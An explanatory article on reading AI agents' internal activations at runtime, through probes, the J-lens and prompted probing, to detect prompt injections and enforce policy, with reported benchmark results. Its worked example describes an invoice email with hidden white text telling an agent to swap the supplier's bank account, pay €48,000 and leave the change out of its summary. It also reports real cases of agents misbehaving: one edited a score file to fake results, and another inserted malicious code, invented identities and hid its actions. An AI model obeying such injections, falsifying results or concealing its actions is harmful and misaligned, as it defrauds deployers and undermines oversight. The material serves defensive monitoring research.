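# Using AI agents' internal signals at runtime for policy enforcement, human escalation and audit logs

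## What are internal signals, and what would companies do with them?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and uses tools to act on other systems. It might search a mailbox, change a database record or send a payment. A company that gives an agent these powers wants some warning when the agent is about to misuse them. For most of the short history of agents, the only places to look for that warning have been the text the agent writes and the actions it takes.

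While a language model runs, it computes a very large quantity of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that patterns in these numbers track things a company would care about, such as whether a web page the agent is reading contains a trick. An internal signal is a score or label computed from the activations while the model is running. It could be a number between 0 and 1 for whether a text looks like a planted instruction, or a short list of words connected with whatever the model is processing. The hope is that companies can use these signals to block an action or call in a person before the action takes effect, or at least to record what was happening inside the model at the time.

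Usually one company, the provider, runs or supplies the model, and another, the deployer, uses it in its own work. The activations normally exist only on the provider's machines, so the deployer usually can't check them for warning signs, even though it often has the most to lose from a bad action.

### One turn of the agent loop

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a new list of numbers for it. These lists are called activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) treats the activations from one layer as a grid, with one list for each of the prompt's *n* tokens and *d* numbers in every list. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every possible next token. Software picks a token, adds it to the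 text and runs the model again to get the next one.

An agent wraps this process in a loop. The surrounding software gives the model its instructions, a description of the tools and everything that has happened in the task so far. In most current systems, the model first writes out some working, called its chain of thought. It then writes a tool call, which is a request for outside software to do something. The software does it and adds the result to the text, and the loop starts again.

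| Stage | Activations | Reasoning text | Can anyone still stop the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads instructions, an email, a web page | Yes, for every token it reads | None yet for this turn | Yes |
| The agent writes its reasoning | Yes, for every token it writes | Yes, growing as it goes | Yes |
| The agent writes a tool call | Yes | Finished | Yes, until the software carries out the call |
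| Outside software carries out the call | None from this agent, which is waiting | Nothing new | Usually not |
| The result comes back | Yes, as the agent reads it | Nothing new until the agent writes again | Only the actions that would follow |

The moment to watch is the tool call, because a tool call is only text. To move money, for example, a model has to write a request in a fixed format for another program to carry out, and the company can make the delay between the end of the request and the program's response as long as it likes.

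*The Logs We've Never Had* (2026), an article from the cloud-security vendor Mitiga, bases its argument on this gap. Only the provider can act on a signal before the next token appears, because that window lasts milliseconds and occurs inside the provider's own servers, but a pending tool call can be held. Mitiga estimates from published examples that tasks with many steps allow seconds to minutes of warning. Nobody has measured this across real workloads, but the reasoning is sound, because activations begin with the first token the agent reads, which may be several steps before it does any damage.

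An agent can cause harm without using a tool, for example by giving a stranger a password in a chat. A deployer can still stop this if its software holds back the finished answer until a check has run, so Mitiga's view that everyone except the provider gets only a record seems too strong. An article on runtime control from ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, lists the assembly of a response among the places where a company can enforce a rule, alongside document retrieval, tool use and outbound actions.

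### What the agent writes, what it does, and what its activations show

People loosely call both a model's chain of thought and its activations "thinking", so the two are easy to confuse. The chain of thought is text the model writes, which anyone with access to it can read. The activations are the computation that produced that text, and they include a good deal that never appears in it.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the J-lens, a method that lists words a model is disposed to say later. The paper uses the name J-space for the set of internal patterns that the J-lens reads. In one experiment, the researchers gave Anthropic's model Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and Claude answered 8. The J-lens listed "spider" partway through the layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When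 the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6, which shows that Claude's answer depended on an intermediate step that was not in the transcript.

The written reasoning is still useful for monitoring. The J-space develops over a single pass through the layers, which limits how much working it can hold, and Anthropic notes that the model can get around this by writing its working down. A long and complicated plan is therefore likely to leave something in the text. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report that draws on interviews with 25 experts, calls the chain of thought the most informative monitoring signal at present. An OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, supports this with experiments in which a weak model monitored a stronger agent. The weak model did better when it could read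 the agent's chain of thought, and it also benefited more from extra computing time.

But nothing ensures that the written reasoning is complete, and it may be getting less useful. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, quotes OpenAI on its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's monitorability has decreased and expects to have much less confidence in its current monitoring if later models continue the trend. It is investigating alternatives, including activation monitoring.

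Companies can also monitor the agent's actions, meaning its tool calls and their effects. Ordinary security software already does this, and it catches a lot. *Rogue AI agents*, another LessWrong post, describes a government test in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, invented fake identities to influence the project's maintainer, and then tried to hide what it had done. Standard security monitoring caught it. The post's author works on reading models' internals, so the example doesn't favor the author's own field. Taylor and colleagues describe monitoring actions alone as a minimum for oversight, which works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating. However, many harmful actions look like routine office work.

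A transcript monitor is a program or model that judges an agent from its text and tool calls, without its activations. Companies do nearly all their monitoring this way today. The case for monitoring activations as well rests on examples like one from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the score file instead. As it wrote the false values, the J-lens listed "manipulation".

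However, a word in a readout doesn't prove that the agent intends to act on it. Mitiga, which is eager to have this data, concedes that "blackmail" might appear while an agent reads a phishing report simply because the agent has understood the report. Taylor and colleagues judge that methods for examining a model's internals are a promising backstop but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Saying that an agent has "noticed" something means only that its activations differ detectably from what they would be if the thing were absent. This doesn't establish whether the agent is aware of anything, but a company doesn't need to know that to decide whether to release a payment.

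### A hidden instruction in an invoice

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the agent reads, meant to redirect the agent. The attack works because the model receives the deployer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's email as one continuous sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give the rules more weight than the email, but nothing keeps the two fully separate.

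In a hypothetical example, a company uses an agent to pay supplier invoices. The agent can read the accounts mailbox, look up and change supplier records, and release payments. Its standing instructions are to pay valid invoices by their due date and to send money only to the bank account on file. An email arrives with an invoice for €48,000, due the same day. The email also contains an instruction below the signature, in white text on a white background, for whoever is processing the invoice to replace the account number on the supplier's record with a new one, then pay, and leave the change out of the summary.

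If the attack succeeds, the agent reads the email, looks up the supplier, requests a change to the account number, requests the payment and reports that it has paid the invoice. It has permission to do all of this, and suppliers do change banks. In its chain of thought, the agent might innocently note that the supplier has sent new bank details and the record needs updating. Because the agent changed the record first, the payment also satisfies the rule about the account on file.

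Activations might show more, and companies would be especially interested in four signals. The descriptions below illustrate how each would look in this case, but the agent is hypothetical, so nobody has measured them.

The earliest signal would indicate that the agent had noticed the injection. It would appear as the agent read the white line, before it wrote anything. Anthropic reports a similar case in which Claude's J-space contained "injection" and "fake" when it read search results that concealed a prompt injection. The company couldn't tell from this signal what the agent would do next, because an agent that recognises a planted instruction may ignore it, as it should, or follow it anyway.

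A signal for sensitive data in use would fire when the agent handled the account numbers. On its own, it would be nearly useless here, because paying any invoice involves an account number. It would be more useful if it fired while the agent was writing an email to an address outside the company.

The agent's objectives would conflict in this case. The due date is a reason to pay now, the standing rule is a reason to use the old account, and the white line is an instruction to use a new one. A signal might register that conflict while the agent was composing its reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentioned it. It might also register the same conflict when an honest supplier really had changed banks at short notice.

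The last of the four signals would indicate that the agent is reasoning toward an unsafe action, in this case diverting the money and concealing it. The company would need to catch this signal before or while the agent writes the tool call that changes the account number, much as "manipulation" appeared while Claude was typing false scores. This signal would be the most valuable of the four to the company, but it would leave the least time to react.

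### A gate, a queue and a log

Companies already have ways to stop an employee from doing something until someone has checked it. For example, a finance department has a rule about who may approve a new bank account, and a payment system that blocks the payment without that approval. In computer security, the component that decides whether an action is allowed is called a policy decision point, and the component that then lets the action through or stops it is called a policy enforcement point.

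For an agent, the decision point and the enforcement point both belong between the model and its tools. In ISACA's article, the decision point considers who made the request, what authority the agent has, how sensitive the data is and which tools the agent may use. It then decides whether to allow the action, allow a reduced form of it, stop it or send it to a person. An internal signal would be one more input. In the invoice case, the decision point might ordinarily let the agent correct a supplier's record, but hold the correction when the same task has produced a strong sign of an injected instruction. ISACA warns that many companies can score the risk of an action but have no enforcement point in the live path, so the workflow continues regardless of the score.

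Researchers who work on written reasoning propose much the same options. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, describes monitors that flag a suspicious response so that the system can block it, replace it with a safer action or send it for closer review.

Escalation means sending the action to a person. The software holds or flags the action and queues it for somebody with the authority to decide. For the invoice, that person is probably a clerk in accounts payable, who can check the change of bank details by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had. The clerk can do this without understanding neural networks, but needs a reason to phone. The tool call alone may not provide one, because it is one routine change among many.

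The third use is to log the signals for later investigation. Suppose the payment goes out and the real supplier complains a month later. An ordinary log would show the email, the change to the record and the transfer, but not whether the agent's processing had registered the white line as a trick or as a normal request. The two failures need different fixes. Mitiga expects investigations of AI incidents to depend on questions like this and says they can't be answered today. Although a log can't recover the €48,000, it has the modest advantage that it doesn't have to be fast.

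### Who runs such monitors today

Some AI providers use internal signals for monitoring. Google DeepMind has put probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect one property from a model's activations, into user-facing versions of Gemini to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks, though Kramár and colleagues studied only what users typed, not what agents did. Anthropic has developed a comparable system for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, notes that both systems focus on misuse by people, not on a model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI has come closer to monitoring agents. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, lists activation probes as the lowest layer of its internal monitoring. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026) reports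 that OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs and the internal traffic of its coding agent Codex skip the probes and go straight to a model that reviews reasoning and tool use.

Most companies that deploy AI agents have no access to the agents' internal signals. Mitiga wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic's customers get no J-space feed and no logs of it, and ISACA's article says most companies can record what their AI systems did but cannot interrupt an action before it happens. A company that runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, can read the model's activations. Other companies can see only the text and the tool calls.

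## How is a model's internal state read while it works?

The simplest way to turn a model's activations into a warning is a linear probe, which multiplies the activations by a set of learned weights and adds up the results to get a single number. Google DeepMind's monitors for Gemini are more elaborate versions of the same idea. Other methods produce a list of words or full sentences, which are easier to read but not necessarily more reliable.

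### The linear probe

Suppose a company wants a probe that detects planted instructions like the one in the invoice email. It collects a few thousand texts, some with a planted instruction and some without, and labels each one 1 or 0. The model processes each text while software saves the activations from one layer. A training program then adjusts the probe's weights until the texts labelled 1 get high scores and the others get low ones. The language model itself doesn't change, which helps keep the compute needed for probes low.

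What a probe can detect depends on which layer it reads. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full research paper on the J-lens, that the first layer's activations encode little beyond the identity of the current token, while those of the last few layers mostly represent the token the model is about to write. Probes therefore tend to read from layers in between. Kramár and colleagues use a layer from the middle of the model, and David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, use one about two-thirds of the way through. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), the choice of layer affected how often a linear probe found the right answers to 29 questions that a small model had answered wrongly. The probe found the right answer in the model's activations in 14 cases at layer 28 and in 18 cases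 at layer 10.

For each token, the probe computes a score:

s = w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations for the token, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The expression w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products. The constant b shifts every score up or down. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. With h = (0.8, 0.1, 0.4), w = (2, −1, 1.5) and b = −1:

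s = (2 × 0.8) + (−1 × 0.1) + (1.5 × 0.4) − 1 = 1.1

The logistic function then converts the score into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−1.1) ≈ 0.75

A score of zero would give p = 0.5. The monitor raises an alarm when p passes the threshold its operator has picked. A p of 0.75 could mean a 75% chance that the email contains a planted instruction only if planted instructions were as common in the company's mailbox as in the training examples, and they are presumably much rarer.

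A high score also doesn't show that the model is using the information. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe may recover something the model encodes but never acts on. The probe may also have learned the wrong thing. David and Fomin cite earlier research in which probes for malicious inputs scored above 98% on familiar kinds of data by picking up trigger words and instruction-like phrasing, but failed on unfamiliar kinds. A probe's accuracy on data resembling its training set is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work in a real mailbox.

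Researchers usually summarise a probe's accuracy as AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random unsafe case above a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detected falsified work by Gemini agents, although the probe missed many cases under a strict limit on false alarms. The probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model read the agents' transcripts, so it measured how GLM-4.7-Flash processed the Gemini agents' work.

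### From many tokens to one score

A probe can score every token, but a decision about an email needs one score for the whole text. Suppose an email has 1,000 tokens. Five of them belong to a planted instruction and score 4, while the other 995 score 0. The average is 20/1,000, or 0.02, which is hard to distinguish from a harmless email's score, but the maximum is 4, which clearly stands out.

Averaging token scores misses short attacks in long texts. Taking the maximum catches them, but one harmless token with a high score is enough to cause a false alarm, and longer texts are more likely to contain one. If one harmless token in 100,000 scored high enough to do this at random, about 1% of harmless 1,000-token emails would cause a false alarm, as would nearly every harmless 900,000-token prompt.

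There are compromises between the two. With an exponential moving average, the monitor keeps a running score, updating it at each token to the average of that token's score and the previous running score, and takes the highest value. With rolling means, it averages every stretch of, say, ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. The table compares the results for the planted instruction, assuming its five tokens are adjacent, with those for a harmless email in which one token happens to score 4.

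| Way of combining 1,000 token scores | Planted instruction: five adjacent tokens at 4 | Harmless email: one stray token at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everything | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 |
| Peak of the moving average | 3.875 | 2 |
| Highest ten-token average | 2 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 1, the ten-token average flags the planted instruction but not the stray token. It would miss an attack whose high-scoring tokens were scattered through the document, because every ten-token stretch would average below the threshold, as it does with the stray token.

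Another option is an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token and takes a weighted average. This works well until the text gets very long. If each of the five suspicious tokens gets 20 times the weight of an ordinary one, together they have about 9% of the total weight in the 1,000-token email, but about 0.01% in a 900,000-token prompt.

### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

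Prompts of that length are realistic for Gemini, and they were the main problem Kramár and colleagues set out to solve in January 2026. They wanted to use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect users asking for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to classify because people defending computer systems ask many of the same questions as people attacking them.

The researchers used nine sets of test prompts, four harmless and five malicious. The harmless sets were ordinary coding requests, legitimate security questions, security conversations that never turned malicious, and coding requests surrounded by so much code that the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The malicious sets were short requests for attacks, conversations that gradually escalated, requests buried in long stretches of code, known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training),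 and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked into a story.

Except in one comparison, the researchers trained the probes only on short prompts and conversations, because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. They then combined the results into one weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The table shows some of the results.

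| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Story attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 14.15% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
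| Rolling-means attention probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

The averaging probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt, as expected from the arithmetic. The moving average caught nearly all of them but raised false alarms on 14% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of the harmless security conversations.

Kramár and colleagues tried several new probe designs. One family, MultiMax, has multiple scoring units called heads. The probe adds up the highest token score from each head, so the rest of the text can't dilute those scores. One version with 20 heads caught every long attack, but it still raised false alarms on 82% of long ordinary prompts.

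The design they selected for further experiments combines an attention probe with rolling means. A small neural network first transforms each token's activations. Ten heads then compute weighted averages within stretches of ten tokens, and the stretch with the highest result determines the score. This probe missed 3% of long attacks and had a false-alarm rate of 1.2% on long ordinary prompts, though it had trained on neither. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to search through about 2,500 designs. This Google system uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the best versions. Its final design resembled MultiMax and did about as well as the one they had selected.

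The paper also tested ordinary Gemini models prompted to act as classifiers. It claims that one variant of the rolling-means probe outperforms all of them, but its results table gives that variant an error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Pro. "Comparable" would be fairer, since the error bars are wide. That is still impressive for something that costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. But the error is weighted heavily toward ordinary traffic, which makes the selected probe look better. It missed twice as many story attacks as Flash and nearly twice as many escalating conversations.

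The probe costs little to run and the language model is better at difficult cases, so it makes sense to use both. Kramár and colleagues call this combination a cascading classifier. The system passes a prompt if its probe score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and otherwise sends it to the language model. Sending 8% of prompts to the language model, Flash, produced a lower error than using either alone, and a cascade could beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

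The accuracy gain may not hold up on new traffic, because most of the error bars overlap and the researchers chose the best settings using the test data. The saving is much more likely to hold up, and it would justify a cascade even if accuracy stayed the same. But a cascade can miss attacks, because the language model never receives one that the probe confidently scores as harmless.

The paper says its findings "informed" Google DeepMind's deployment of probes in Gemini, but this doesn't establish that the selected design is the one in use. The error rates come from test sets, not live operation. Kramár and colleagues also didn't investigate whether a probe could flag a response partway through, which a company would need if an agent went wrong after reading an innocent request. Their techniques also did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

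### Adding a question before reading the activations

In prompted probing, the monitor adds a short question or instruction after the input, and a probe reads the model's activations at the end of the added text. For example, the text might tell the model to begin its response with "Input is malicious" or "Input is benign". By the last token of that instruction, the model is preparing to write a label, so the information that separates the two classes should be concentrated in its activations. David and Fomin credit the idea to Tillman and Mossing, who tested it on OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025.

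While a model reads, its software stores intermediate results for each token to avoid recomputing them. The monitor can add the instruction in a temporary branch of this store, read the activations there and then delete the branch. The user sees none of this, and the model answers exactly as it would have without the monitor. This adds little computation, since the main instruction in David and Fomin's tests was only 29 tokens long.

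David and Fomin, of the security company Zenity, tested which part of the added text produces the effect. In October 2026 they published tests of seven additions on three open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B), using 13 collections of jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary chats. Each time, they trained the probe on all but one collection and tested it on the one left out, which is much harder than testing it on new examples from a collection it was trained on.

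Asking the model for a malicious-or-benign label raised AUROC by about 0.038 on Llama and 0.032 on Gemma. Asking for a label of "A" or "B", without saying what either letter meant, worked almost as well, with gains of 0.036 and 0.027. Telling the model to read the message carefully or giving it an unrelated fact about the ocean had little effect on average, though the ocean fact raised AUROC by 0.013 on Gemma. David and Fomin conclude that the ranking improves because the model is asked to classify. Naming the criterion helps only when the monitor has to keep false alarms very rare.

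The wording still matters more than that conclusion suggests. On Llama, an instruction to classify the input's grammar helped, while one about its length made the probe worse. The instruction to read carefully did no harm on average, but it lowered the AUROC on one collection from 0.83 to 0.63. Qwen gained little from any of the additions, probably in part because its probe was already close to perfect. On two collections where Llama's probe had more room for improvement, the malicious-or-benign instruction raised its AUROC by about 0.10. The method also helped pooled probes of the kind Google DeepMind tested, improving 110 of 120 combinations.

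These tests all used incoming text. They show that prompted probing can improve a detector for malicious inputs, but not whether a similar question would help in the middle of an agent's task.

### How the J-lens produces a list of words

Unlike all of these probes, the J-lens can be used without deciding beforehand what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues build it by measuring how small changes in a model's activations affect what the model might write.

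Imagine nudging one number in a middle layer very slightly and recording how every number in the final layer changes, both at the current token and at later ones. Do this for every number in the middle layer, and the result is a table of sensitivities, which mathematicians call a Jacobian. A Jacobian from one prompt would mix up the model's general tendency to talk about something with the way it happens to use that information in that prompt. The researchers therefore average over many token positions and 1,000 prompts:

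J = average of (change in final-layer activations ÷ change in middle-layer activations)

This gives one matrix, J, for each layer. To read an activation h, the software multiplies h by J to estimate the activation's typical effect on the final layer. It then rescales the result and scores it against the model's stored pattern for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens make up the list.

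This made-up example uses vectors of two numbers and leaves out the rescaling. Let h be (0.2, 1), and let the rows of J be (1, 0.5) and (0, 1). Multiplying J by h gives (0.7, 1). If the model's pattern for "spider" is (1, 1) and its pattern for "table" is (1, −1), "spider" scores 0.7 + 1 = 1.7 and "table" scores 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. "Spider" has the higher score, although the model may never write it.

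Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, found that ten prompts of 128 tokens seem to be enough to build the lens. He also reproduced the core results on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B. His findings appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of outside reactions to the research, published by Anthropic. Anthropic has also released code for the method.

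### What the swap experiments show

The swap experiments test whether a list of words influences the model's answer or is only a by-product of its work. To change Claude's answer from 8 legs to 6 in the spider example, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the activations pointed along the "spider" and "ant" patterns, exchanged the two amounts and left everything else unchanged.

They repeated this on 50 questions that each required an unstated intermediate step. The swap changed the answer to the predicted one in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model was using the concept to work out the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" pattern already contains a bit of "8", so that the swap simply inserts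 a new answer.

Words in the readout can influence what the model does, but they don't always. When Claude read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether Claude had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it or continue the passage. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language Claude named and changed the author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

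The readout can also miss information that the model is using. Claude keeps track of the length of a line so that it can break the line in the right place, but numbers appear in the readout only when someone asks about the length. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that misbehaviour that training had made automatic might bypass the J-space in the same way. They call the J-lens a useful addition to the tools for monitoring a model, but they don't claim that it is sufficient.

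These experiments give the J-lens better causal support than an ordinary probe, but they don't validate every readout. If "fraud" appears in the readout while an agent handles an invoice, the company would need to intervene on that word in that case to find out whether it affected what the agent did.

### Where the J-lens goes wrong

The J-lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a reader has to realise that they belong together. A concept without a one-token name may not appear clearly. The list of words also doesn't show how they relate. If it contains "supplier", "fake" and "account", a reader can't tell whether the supplier or the account is supposed to be fake, or whether the agent is detecting a deception or planning one.

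Some J-lens readouts make no sense to the researchers, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. This is unsurprising, because the method replaces everything the remaining layers do with one averaged matrix. Nanda expects the J-lens to produce many false positives and miss important things, but he says practically every existing method of reading a model's internals has the same problems. He thinks it will be most useful for suggesting explanations for investigators to test.

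Few measurements of the J-lens's accuracy exist so far. On the 29 questions in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, the J-lens found the right answer in the activations 25 times and the linear probe, at its better layer, found it 18 times, a difference that was not statistically significant. The logit lens, a simpler method that skips the Jacobian and compares middle-layer activations directly with the vocabulary, found it 21 times.

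*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the J-lens to predict whether a model would write a particular marker in its reply. The results depended heavily on which words the researchers looked for. Anthropic's word list gave a median AUROC of 0.531 across four sets of prompts, barely better than guessing, while a longer list gave 0.717. An automatic alarm based on the J-lens therefore needs someone to choose the words, even if the J-lens itself needs no labelled examples, and a poor choice can make the alarm nearly useless.

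### Turning activations into sentences

Researchers try to describe activations in ordinary sentences in several ways. They can insert an activation into a prompt and have the model explain it, or train another model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about it. They can also train a system to describe an activation in words and then reconstruct the activation from the description. These descriptions can express relationships that the J-lens can't, such as who is deceiving whom.

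Methods that use a language model to describe activations in words can produce plausible sentences that aren't true. Gurnee and colleagues warn of descriptions with no basis in the activations, and of substantially higher costs. The evidence so far is limited but discouraging. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* provides a direct comparison on one set of prompts, where an activation oracle reached an AUROC of 0.562. The J-lens reached 0.676 with Anthropic's word list and 0.821 with the longer one. A single experiment can't show how good these methods might become, but a company shouldn't treat a fluent explanation as better evidence than a bare score.

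### Choosing between the methods

The right method depends largely on whether the company knows what it is looking for and who will use the result.

| Method | What someone must specify in advance | Running cost | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or pooled probe | Labelled examples of one property | Very low, because the model has already computed the activations | Error rates on test data; the score comes without a reason |
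| Probe with a language-model classifier | Labelled examples, two thresholds and a classification prompt | Low on average, with a language-model call for uncertain cases | Error rates, and the classifier's verdict on the text |
| Prompted probe | Labelled examples and the added instruction | A few dozen extra tokens per reading | Error rates, separately for each wording |
| J-lens | Nothing for a manual reading; a word list for an automatic alarm | One matrix multiplication per layer | Whether the words fit the situation |
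| Activation-to-text method | A prompt or a trained describing model | High, because a model must write each description | Whether other evidence supports the description |

For the invoice agent, a probe is the natural choice for a check that runs on every email, because the company can define in advance what counts as a planted instruction, collect examples and measure how often the probe is wrong. But if the probe holds the payment, the accounts clerk sees only a score, not the reason for it. A J-lens readout containing "injection" and "fake" would give the clerk a better idea of what to look for in the email. The clerk could then find the white text and judge it directly.

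## Can a monitor tell whether an agent has noticed or obeyed an injected instruction?

Monitors can usually tell when an agent has read an injected instruction, but they are much less reliable at predicting whether the agent will obey it. Researchers say an agent that has read the instruction is "exposed" and one that is going to obey it is "committed". The invoice agent is exposed once it reads the white text below the supplier's signature, and it is committed if it is going to change the account number as instructed.

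An agent that obeys an injected instruction may have recognised the trick, or it may have mistaken the instruction for a genuine request from the supplier. The company's response should depend on both whether the agent recognised the trick and whether it obeyed.

| What the invoice agent does | Would a good exposure monitor fire? | Would a good commitment monitor fire? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
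| Recognises the trick and ignores it | Yes | No | Let the agent continue, and report the email to the security team |
| Recognises the trick and obeys | Yes | Yes | Hold the account change and phone the supplier |
| Obeys with no sign of recognition | Perhaps | Yes | Hold the account change; if neither monitor fires, only a rule about account changes will stop it |

If the company stopped the agent every time it read an injected instruction, anyone who knew the address of the accounts mailbox could hold up payments by emailing one. An exposure alarm is a good reason to look at the email, but the company needs to know whether the agent has committed to following the instruction before deciding what to do with the agent.

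### Comparing activations before and after reading

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, developed an early method for detecting injections from activations. The model first processes the user's request alone, and software saves the activations of the last token. The model then processes the request together with an outside document, and the software saves the activations again. The probe scores the difference:

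δ = h(request and document) − h(request)

Both readings include the user's request, so the subtraction should leave mostly what the document added.

The researchers trained the probe on harmless injected tasks, such as trivia questions inserted into encyclopedia paragraphs, and also tested it on jailbreaks and malicious requests. The best linear probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.99 on six open-weight models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. In a harder test, the clean documents contained the same questions as the injected ones, but only in passing ("you may be wondering"). At layer 23 of one small model, the probe still separated clean from injected documents with an AUROC of 0.997, but at layer 7 its AUROC was only 0.577. The later layers evidently distinguish questions that merely appear in a text from those addressed to the model.

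But the method couldn't predict whether the model would obey. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the attacks and had GPT-4 judge which ones had worked. A distance measure based on the same activations gave similar results for attacks that worked and attacks that failed. They see this as an advantage, because they think a document should never give the model instructions. That principle suits a search assistant but not an invoice agent, whose job is to act on requests that arrive by email.

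They also left open whether the probe was detecting the meaning of the new task or only a change in where instructions appeared in the text. Later researchers worked on both problems, and moved from single documents to agents that use tools over several turns.

### Exposure in tool-using agents

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) reports a broad test of such agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, office and travel tasks in which some tool results contain injected instructions. The researchers labelled each point where the agent was about to write as exposed if the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of what the agent did next. They applied a linear probe to the activations just before the agent's first token.

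The researchers trained each probe on eight combinations of task environment, attack wording and agent instructions. The hardest test used 16 combinations in which all three were new. The AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across eight open-weight models, the largest of which, Kimi-K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Probes with random weights averaged between 0.46 and 0.59. The trained probes' scores are somewhat inflated, because for each model the researchers reported the layer that did best on the test itself.

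For Qwen3-8B, 256 training examples were enough for a probe to learn the signal with an AUROC of 0.909, and a probe trained on the full AgentDojo set reached 0.965 on two other benchmarks. When Qwen3-8B reread transcripts from other models' agents, its probe detected injections about as well as those models' own probes. A deployer with no access to its agent's activations could therefore have a small open-weight model read the transcripts and probe that model instead. This works because exposure to an injection is determined by the text, which the second model also reads.

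Dong and colleagues also tested the probes against attacks designed to get past defences. In one test, a language model rewrote injections until they hijacked the agent, and the probes still reached AUROCs of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. However, the injections were rewritten to fool the agent, not the probes, so the result is little evidence of how the probes would perform against an attacker trying to avoid detection. In another test, they added a sentence telling the model not to encode any awareness of the injection. The probes still worked, but this is a weak attack.

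### Agents that register an injection and obey it

An agent can still obey an injected instruction that a probe detects. In the eight hardest settings, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 47.2% of the time, even though a probe could detect the injections in its activations. Dong and colleagues call this the knowledge–action gap. They found similar signals of exposure to injections, with AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945, in the base versions of two models, which their developers had not yet trained as assistants. So the information is present before assistant training, and that training apparently doesn't get the model to act on it.

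The researchers examined the agent's written reasoning from 634 turns in which the probe had detected an injection. Two kinds of failure were common: the agent never mentioned the risk, or it mentioned the risk but went ahead anyway. Both ways of obeying in the invoice example are therefore realistic. When the agent reasoned effectively about defending itself, the attack failed 92.9% of the time.

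This suggested a defence in which software inserts a short warning about injections at the start of the agent's reasoning when the probe's score passes 0.5, and keeps doing so for the next three turns. The success rate of attacks fell from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B.

Most of that protection came from the warning. Inserting it on every turn, whatever the probe detected, cut the attack success rates to 3.6% and zero. Using the probe to decide when to warn interfered less with ordinary work. Qwen3-8B completed 69.1% of its normal tasks that way, but only 54.3% with constant warnings. A plain reminder after every tool result, which doesn't require access to activations, did almost as well as the probe on Qwen3.5-27B but still let 18.2% of attacks through on Qwen3-8B. The reminder is worth trying first because it costs almost nothing.

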